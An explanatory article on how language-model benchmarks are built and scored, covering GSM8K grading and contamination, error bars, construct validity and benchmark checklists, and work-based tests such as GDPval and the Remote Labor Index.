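# Building benchmarks for trustworthy language models: realism, human values and keeping answers out of training data

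## What is a language-model benchmark, and what makes its score trustworthy?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items a model answered correctly. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to track their progress. Companies publish the scores in product announcements, and customers, journalists and government testing institutes treat them as evidence of what a model can do.

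The methods behind benchmark scores are less settled than the scores' prominence suggests. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark testing. NIST wrote in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

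### One question on its way to a score

GSM8K is a good first example because it is simple and most of what can happen to a benchmark has happened to it. The AI company OpenAI released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It has about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, about 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them, and each takes two to eight steps to solve. Hired writers invented the problems and other workers solved them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a problem entered the set only when the writer's and solver's answers agreed.

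In one of the paper's sample problems, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of them drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. How many sodas are left? Tina bought 36 and they drank 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 14 are left.

A tester gives this item to a model through a harness, the software that runs the test. The harness puts the question in a prompt (perhaps with a request to work step by step and finish with the answer), limits the length of the reply, and saves it. The form of the reply can affect the score a good deal. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its working and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

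The model writes a few lines of working and ends with "14 sodas". The grader is whatever determines if that answer is right. For GSM8K, it is a short program that extracts the final number from the reply and checks it against an answer key. The working isn't graded, so a model can get the point through bad reasoning that happens to produce the right number.

A model's score can depend on how the harness picks out the number from each reply. A strict rule accepts a number only after an expected phrase, while a flexible one accepts a number from looser text. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applied both, and used a variant of GSM8K with better rules for reading messy replies. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues on a model whose training data and code are all public, describes an extreme case. The team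 trained an early version on conversations that contained special formatting markers. The model began to put the markers into its own replies, the harness could no longer read the answers, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, though the model could presumably still do the arithmetic. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the developers of a popular harness, lists this sensitivity to the test's setup among the main obstacles to reliable evaluation.

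In Tina's problem, the program extracts the model's correct answer, 14, and marks it wrong because the key has 11. The worked solution in the paper adds up the sodas as 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25, but the 3 doesn't correspond to anyone at the party.

Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems had serious errors, which looks optimistic. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 of the test problems to several strong models and read every problem that at least one model missed. They discarded 26 as badly written, including one in which a farmer has ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end, and corrected the answer to one more.

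The last step is to average the item scores, each of which is 1 or 0. On this benchmark of 1,000 items, a score of 80% means 800 ones and 200 zeros, though some of the zeros, and conceivably some of the ones, were scored incorrectly.

### How models learn, and how a test gets into the lessons

A GSM8K score is weaker evidence that a model can solve math problems if the model has already seen the answers. Because of how developers build models, they can easily expose a model to the answers by accident.

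Training starts with pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet, clean it, and have the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word), adjusting the model's internal numbers after its mistakes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models work, credits this stage with most of a model's knowledge of language and facts. Ettinger and colleagues trained models of modest size on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Nobody reads that much text before training. GSM8K is free to download from two of the best-known sites for code and data, so developers who collect text from the web will probably collect it too, unless somebody filters it out.

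Developers next fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. A GSM8K problem with its worked solution is already such a pair. Using the training problems this way is legitimate, since Cobbe and colleagues published them for that purpose. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes another open model, lists 7,473 of them in that model's fine-tuning data. But developers also reuse one another's datasets, and so can take in test items they never chose to include. Ettinger and colleagues found whole test and validation sets inside existing collections, and a complete copy of GSM8K in their own data.

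The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a reward makes the successful kind of attempt more likely in future. In one form, the reward comes from people's preferences between answers. In another, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes as more recent, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer, just as in grading GSM8K. A benchmark with an answer key can therefore be used for training without any conversion.

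Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data, whether copied exactly or reworded. It does not always raise the score, but it means we can no longer assume that the model worked out the answers. A benchmark can also have a milder influence on a model, even if none of its items enter the training data, when developers use its results to guide training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, developers typically alternate between rounds of later-stage training and testing until the results satisfy them.

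### Validity and repeatability

Validity is the extent to which a score is evidence about the thing the benchmark claims to measure, which specialists call the construct. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, treats it as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test alone. For example, a 95% on GSM8K is decent evidence that a model can solve short arithmetic problems written in English, but interpreting the same score as a measure of "mathematical reasoning" requires a good deal more evidence.

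Repeatability is the extent to which the same test, run again on the same model, gives the same result. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get Tina's sodas right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Ettinger and colleagues measured this by running their tests three times on each of 14 models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. On GPQA, a smaller set of hard science questions, it was about 1.5. Turning the randomness down to zero does not cure the problem entirely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that answers still vary for other reasons, such as the way a provider's computers batch requests together. (The Network is a group of government bodies, including those of the US,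 the UK and Japan.)

### How much of a score is luck

Even a perfectly repeatable test contains luck, because somebody had to pick the items. Another 500 problems of the same kind would have included a few more that a given model finds easy, or a few fewer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, as a pollster treats voters. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool, then follows from ordinary statistics. For items marked right or wrong it is

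SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items.

If a model scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to each side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers drew many new sets of 500 items and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the full pool.

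The interval narrows with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. A margin of about 1.8 points requires 2,000 problems. HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has only 164 items, so a score of 80% on it has a margin of about 6 points either side.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. The MGSM benchmark, for example, has 250 school arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, making 2,500 items. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will probably misunderstand it in German too, so the 2,500 items provide less information than 2,500 independent ones would. When Miller accounted for this using real results, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It tripled on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage.

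*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Someone who cares only about those 500 items can ignore the uncertainty from which questions were chosen and consider only the variation between runs. But almost everyone wants to know how the model will do on similar problems, and the wider interval is the right one for that.

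Comparing two models takes more care than scoring one. Suppose one scores 80% and the other 84% on the same 500 items. With only the two totals, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.8 points, so the 4-point lead could be luck. Item-by-item results reduce that margin, because both models tend to fail the same hard items and that shared difficulty cancels out. At a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, which Miller uses as an illustration, the margin shrinks to about 3.4 points and the lead becomes statistically significant. Published rankings often skip this step. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

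The standard error measures only the uncertainty due to chance. It doesn't account for Tina's faulty answer key, test items in the training data, or a benchmark whose questions cover less than its name suggests. A badly contaminated test with 5,000 items will give a wrong score with a very small standard error.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too near the top for it to distinguish them. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated by extrapolating from their results that a model would need 10^16 parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest, to solve 80% of GSM8K through fine-tuning alone. Vendrow and colleagues report that by early 2025 leading models scored about 95% and some developers had stopped publishing their scores. At 95% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, and real mistakes are hard to separate from faulty questions.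 GSM8K is now mainly used to test smaller models and models that are still being trained.

### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

In the phrase "trustworthy benchmark", "trustworthy" can describe the test or the model being tested, and writers do not always say which they mean.

In one sense, a benchmark is trustworthy if people can rely on its score. This requires that the items measure what the benchmark is named for, the answer key is correct, a second run gives a similar result, and the model hasn't already seen the answers. This standard applies to any measuring instrument, including tests of arithmetic and tests of honesty.

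In the other sense, the benchmark tests whether a model behaves in a trustworthy way, for example by telling the truth, refusing to help with serious harm, or treating people fairly. NIST uses this sense when it links its collection of measurement tools to the "trustworthy characteristics" of AI systems. Such tests usually measure what a model tends to do, whereas GSM8K measures what it can do. The International Network calls these tests propensity evaluations and leaves them out of its guidance, which mostly covers capability tests.

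A benchmark's score can be trustworthy even if the benchmark does not measure whether the model is. A flawless arithmetic test, for example, does not measure a model's honesty, and a test of honesty can have ambiguous questions and wrong answers in its key. When a company reports a high score on a "trustworthiness" benchmark, a reader has to ask both whether the model behaved well on the test items and whether the items were good.

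### Two conflicts

People who build benchmarks want tasks that resemble real use and tests that they can repeat and grade, but these aims are in tension. Tina's sum has one right answer, which will be the same next year, and a program can check it instantly. Planning the drinks for an actual party, with live prices, a budget and guests who change their minds, is closer to what people ask of a model. But the prices will have changed by the next run, and many plans would be acceptable.

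Builders also have to decide whether to publish the test items. If they do, anyone can inspect the test, rerun it and find mistakes such as the stray 3 in Tina's solution, but people can also train models on it, deliberately or not. Keeping the items secret keeps them out of training data, but then outsiders can't check the answer key.

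## Does the score measure what the benchmark's name says?

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" or "honesty" directly, so there is no obvious standard for checking the scores of a benchmark named after either. Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier with traits such as anxiety, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their vocabulary for it from psychology.

### Construct validity

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Its main new idea was construct validity, which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as an attribute we suppose people have and expect their test performance to reflect.

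Their example is an imaginary test X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough if you only want to predict sweaty palms. But if you say that X measures proneness to anxiety, somebody can object that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

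We need more results to settle this. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, as we would expect if it measures anxiety. It barely correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against the idea that it measures ambition. The anxiety interpretation gains support as its predictions come true and the rival explanations fail, though no single result proves it.

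The same goes for anyone who takes a high GSM8K score as a sign of good reasoning. The score could instead come from, for example, memorised answers or skill at one style of problem.

### Kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl listed construct validity alongside other types, such as content and predictive validity. Researchers now tend to use construct validity as the umbrella term and treat the others as kinds of evidence for it.

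Content validity is the extent to which a benchmark's items cover the whole construct. Exams written for people can leave gaps that are easy to miss. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can work with large ones. Benchmark builders can look for such gaps with *BenchBrowser* (2026), which searches many benchmarks for items relevant to a particular use.

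Ecological validity is the extent to which a benchmark's task resembles something people do outside the test. In some benchmarks, a model gets a question in plain English and the structure of a database, and has to write the query that would find the answer, which is something office workers want done. In others, a model reads invented conversations and answers questions about what each character believes, which hardly anyone needs.

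An unrealistic test can still be useful if it has predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict something we care about. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test of manipulating blocks, a skill that doesn't matter to an employer but may predict something that does.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that ought to require common sense, such as interpreting an indirect request. They ran 23 freely downloadable models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight of these other tasks. The benchmarks predicted performance fairly well on two tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events is plausible, but weakly or inconsistently on the other six. A model's rank differed by six places on average between a commonsense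 benchmark and one of the other tasks, which is a large difference among 23 models.

When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, none of the correlations remained statistically significant, although 23 models is a small sample for this kind of analysis. The eight tasks are themselves tests, one with only 31 items, so we still don't know how well commonsense benchmarks predict behaviour in actual use.

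A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those from other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with those from tests of different constructs. Test X had both, because its scores correlated with the anxiety scale but not with social class. Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models, because a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others.

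*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, four of which are meant to represent professional work or multi-step tool use. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Zhu then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations, and the work benchmarks did not form a dimension of their own.

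However, when Zhu predicted the scores on each work benchmark from the other eleven, using three dimensions worked slightly better than using one. The advantage disappeared with some prediction methods, and when it appeared, it also appeared for the academic benchmarks. So the scores probably reflect more than one ability, but there is little sign that the work benchmarks isolate a separate "economic" one.

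Scores on different benchmarks may be correlated partly because they all reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores using psychologists' standard methods are often stand-ins for the model's parameter count. Safety benchmarks can have a similar problem when their scores track general capability.

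### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark builders address these issues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those, kept 445, and recorded how each paper defined its construct, chose its items, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

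The reviewers found a definition of the construct in 78.2% of the papers, but considered 47.8% of those definitions contested ("harmlessness" is a typical example). That leaves only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to building a test, without first settling on one explicit version of the concept.

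Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, at least in part. The error-bar formula in the previous section assumes that items are sampled at random, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks involved any random sampling. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

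Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured its construct. Authors could meet this low standard just by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Comparisons with results from a more realistic setting were much rarer. The reviewers recorded only 23, though they judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic already.

Some of these percentages are shakier than they look, because the reviewers often disagreed. For 46 of the papers, two reviewers answered the same questions independently. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement we would expect from chance:

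κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the fraction of papers on which the two reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random answering gives about 0. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

Kappa varied widely around this average. It was 0.939 for whether a benchmark was publicly available. The reviewers agreed on only 53.7% of papers about whether the paper defined its construct. Chance agreement on this yes-or-no question is taken as 50%, so kappa was (0.537 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.07. Agreement was also poor on how realistic the task was (0.146), whether the paper gave evidence of validity (0.305) and whether the definition was contested (0.317).

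Another team could easily have arrived at a figure quite different from 78.2%. Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for the finding on statistics, but it is probably more reliable, because it is easier to check whether a paper contains error bars than to judge whether its definition is good enough.

### Eight recommendations, tried on GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist, and applied them to GSM8K as a demonstration.

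1. Define the construct. Cobbe and colleagues described their items as grade-school math problems that are useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", and said that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would measure how much each skill contributes, for example by labelling how much of it every problem demands.
2. Measure the construct and only the construct. The problems also require arithmetic, and a slip in multiplication can hide sound reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 36 − 22, for the grader to work out.
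3. Choose representative items. The problem writers worked from varied prompts, and other people checked the results. Bean and colleagues would add reworded versions of the problems, because small changes in wording can throw a model off.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data. GSM8K has no problem here, because its writers produced all the items from scratch.
5. Prepare for contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend adding a canary string (a unique marker that helps developers filter the files out of training data) and a set of unpublished items. Scores dropped on GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems, which suggests that contamination had occurred.
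6. Use statistics to compare models. Cobbe and colleagues reported standard deviations over several runs. These reflect variation between runs but not luck in the choice of items.
7. Analyse the errors. Cobbe and colleagues did not do this. Other researchers later sorted models' mistakes on GSM8K into types, and used the results to improve models.
8. Justify the validity of the benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues explained how their dataset improved on earlier ones in quality and scale. Bean and colleagues would also have liked a discussion of how math problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

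They conclude that GSM8K is "generally valid" as a measure of performance on grade-school math questions, but that problems start when people treat it as a measure of "logical reasoning". To support a claim about reasoning, someone would need to show that models with higher GSM8K scores also do better on, say, logic puzzles and legal arguments, and by more than we would expect from their size alone.

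Bean and colleagues arguably give GSM8K too much credit for its human checks under the checklist's third recommendation, which is to verify the quality of every item. Those checks missed the stray 3 in the solution to Tina's soda problem and a number of badly written questions. A builder can therefore honestly report having checked every item and still have a faulty answer key.

### What the review leaves out

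The review covers only conference papers up to 2024. It leaves out tests that AI companies released without peer review, benchmarks from specialist venues, and anything that requires audio or video. In a trial on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini missed one of the nine it should have kept, so it probably discarded some relevant papers from the review. A single reviewer did the main reading for most of the 445 papers.

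Benchmarks have also changed a good deal since 2024. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to find and classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks between January 2022 and August 2026. About three quarters came out after 2024. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share of papers that tested agents (models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser) rose from 9.0% to 28.3%, and the share that used a language model as a grader rose from 25.8% to 40.3%.

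Wang did not measure how accurately the model labelled these features, but the increases are large enough that they would remain even if a fair number of labels were wrong. The percentages from Bean and colleagues are therefore best read as describing academic benchmarks up to 2024. Their checklist also has no items about an agent's tools or environment.

### Other ways to rate a benchmark

*BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, is the best-known earlier assessment. It scored 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for general-purpose models such as language models, against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Each criterion was worth up to 15 points. MMLU, the widely used set of exam questions, had the lowest average at 5.5, while the science benchmark GPQA had 11.0. For 14 of the 24, the builders neither ran the same model more than once nor reported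 any uncertainty, and 17 had no easy way to reproduce the original results.

BetterBench mostly assesses whether a benchmark is clear and usable. All criteria have equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as a definition of what the benchmark tests. Reuel and colleagues left construct validity out of the scoring because judging it would require in-depth analysis by experts in each subject.

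A year later, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmarks can mislead someone deciding, for example, whether a model is safe to deploy. It listed 57 ways this could happen and 196 countermeasures, and scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on a scale called BenchRisk. GSM8K averaged 31. It scored 60 for consistency, but only 17 for how completely it covers its subject and 5 for how well it will hold up over time. The highest average, 74, went to AILuminate, a safety benchmark that at least one member of the BenchRisk team had helped to create.

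BenchRisk and BetterBench rate benchmarks quite differently. GPQA scored twice as high as MMLU on BetterBench, but on BenchRisk they scored 43 and 40. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two sets of scores. This is partly because builders gain points on BetterBench for making their test data accessible, but on BenchRisk for keeping it private.

Some newer methods use published results instead of expert judgement. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates a benchmark by combining how well it separates models, how far it is from saturation, and how widely developers have adopted it. This helps in choosing between benchmarks, but one that measures the wrong thing could still do well on all three.

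### Do checklists make scores more predictive?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A proper test would compare benchmarks whose builders followed a checklist with similar ones whose builders did not, to see which group's scores better predicted performance elsewhere.

There is decent evidence that a checklist can make grading more accurate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for tests of agents and uses it to assess ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability, or fail despite having it. In the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some requests are impossible to fulfil, and the grader counted an empty reply to them as a success, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark,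 reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Errors of that size probably hurt prediction, but the team did not measure this.

The results on common sense are less encouraging. Gevers and Daelemans tested the four original benchmarks and a repaired version of each, in which other researchers had removed bad items or rewritten the text. Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals did, and none was reliably better at predicting the other tasks. The fourth, a paraphrase of the WinoGrande benchmark, was clearly worse at predicting the false-belief task, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.88 for the original.

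Checklists may still be useful, since the repairs addressed only faulty items and wording, not the choice of task. Faulty items may also lower every model's score by a similar amount, in which case removing them makes the scores more accurate without changing the ranking. Gevers and Daelemans argue that anyone who revises a benchmark should have to show that the new scores predict performance on outside tasks better than the old ones, and that they add to what general ability already predicts.

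## How close can test tasks come to real use?

A benchmark's scores are more likely to predict performance in real use if its tasks come from real use. The review by Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks have such tasks. Since 2025, several teams have tried to make tasks more realistic, mostly by hiring professionals to write them or by buying projects that freelancers had already finished.

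### Where the tasks come from

Exam questions are the test tasks least like real use. A benchmark builder can collect thousands of them with answers, and a program can grade them in seconds, but people rarely need a model to choose between four options. Progress on exams is also hard to translate into practical usefulness. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but an employer can't tell from that gain how much more useful the models became.

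Invented puzzles are no closer to real use, but they let a builder test one ability while excluding most prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the player has to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. Scores can depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

Logs of chatbot conversations contain what people typed, including vague requests and typos. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* by choosing 1,024 tasks from more than a million logged conversations. Most such requests have no single right answer, so they are harder to grade. Logs also include only what people already think of asking a chatbot, and leave out work they would hand over if the models were better.

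Benchmark builders can also pay professionals for a task and the work they produced for it. This gives the builder a realistic request and a human result to compare with the model's. It is expensive, and the builder usually has to edit the task so that someone who has never met the client could do it. SWE-bench and FrontierCode do something similar for programming, using open-source software projects.

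Unlike written tasks, simulations respond to what a model does. In OSWorld, an agent operates the programs on a simulated desktop computer. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld's second version, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. But tasks can be unrealistic even when the setting is realistic. The research group Epoch AI (2025) found that OSWorld's tasks were simple and that success often depended on how an agent interpreted ambiguous instructions.

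Live deployment is the most realistic source of test tasks, since the tasks are real use. It is also the hardest to learn from, because users bring different tasks, there is seldom a reference answer, and people give a model the jobs they already trust it with. Mistakes in deployment can also harm real people.

This order is only approximate. A simulated customer with a trivial request may be less realistic than a written brief for a week's work.

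### How OpenAI built GDPval

The best-known benchmark of commissioned work is OpenAI's *GDPval*. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption statistics lag behind what a technology can do. They wanted a measure that would give earlier warning.

They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the five mostly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. They used O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

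OpenAI then recruited people from those occupations who had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. Each expert wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files needed, and supplied the finished work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices, following international health standards. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

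Another expert from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The usual headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's work at least as good as the human's.

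The comparison was not completely blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert who recognised a model's style could have favoured or penalised that model.

When GDPval launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the more recent GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, has its own version of the benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 45-point gap means that the older model should win about 56% of direct comparisons.

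### What a GDPval score means

A score of 74% doesn't measure how much of a job a model can do, and some of the other 26% of its work may still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. Across the tasks in general, two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

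These tasks partly reward presentation. GPT-5 left stray black squares in over half of its PDFs until it was given a prompt that, among other instructions, told it to check its layouts. The prompt eliminated the squares and raised the model's win rate by about five percentage points. A client would care about the squares too, but it is odd for a measure of professional ability to depend partly on them.

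The most useful calculation in the paper is about time. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, checks the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The speed-up compared with working alone is

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

where H is the human's working time, M the model's, R the time needed to review the result, and w the probability that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, M about 4.5, R 109 and w 0.39. The denominator is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone is 90 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been slower than without it.

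The formula is crude. It treats the win rate as the probability that the work is usable, which is probably too harsh given how many outputs were rated "acceptable but subpar". It errs in the other direction by ignoring the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

GDPval leaves out physical work, tasks that need proprietary software or personal data, and anything that involves talking to other people. It also gives the model all the context in one prompt, although finding out what the boss wants is often a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the missing context matters by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

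### A test built from freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought projects that freelancers on the platform Upwork had already completed, instead of asking experts to write tasks. They also added some other digital work with its creators' permission. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for the brief, the input files and the finished work. They cut an initial 550 projects to 240.

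The projects include animating an advertisement, designing a ring in 3D and producing a floor plan from a scanned drawing. Freelancers took 28.9 hours on average to complete the original work, though half of the projects took under 11.5. For each project, three evaluators compare the model's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the model's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

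| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Origin | Written by professionals from their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average time to grade | Over an hour | 11.4 minutes |
| Top score at launch (October 2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
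| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The leaderboard gives no confidence interval, but the usual formula gives the leading score a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either side. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

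Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham report that models in the first round had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. By the time the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced the 15.8%, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The earlier models' scores come from weaker setups, so the comparison exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

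Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but this is weak evidence that the evaluators can recognise acceptable work. Nearly every project failed, so evaluators would often agree even by chance. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. This comparison isn't exact, because individual evaluators may have passed more than 2.5%. As a partial safeguard, the team audited every deliverable marked as a success.

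### Why the two give such different pictures

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so either result would have been a very poor guide to the other.

Length probably isn't the main reason, even though the freelance projects are longer. Models win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index were flat or even slightly higher for projects that took people longer. Brand and Burnham mention both length and models' general weakness at anything other than text as possible explanations.

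A stricter standard doesn't seem to explain it either. On GDPval, a model's report loses if the expert grader prefers the human's, even if the model's is usable. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index can pass work that is slightly less polished than the freelancer's, as long as it meets the brief equally well and a client would accept it.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also differ in the kind of work they test. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index is mostly multimedia. Mazeika and colleagues found that the agents' few early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and collecting data from the web. The failures included an 8-second video where the client had asked for 8 minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. Some failures were due to the available software, because programs such as Photoshop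 don't run on the Linux computers the agents used.

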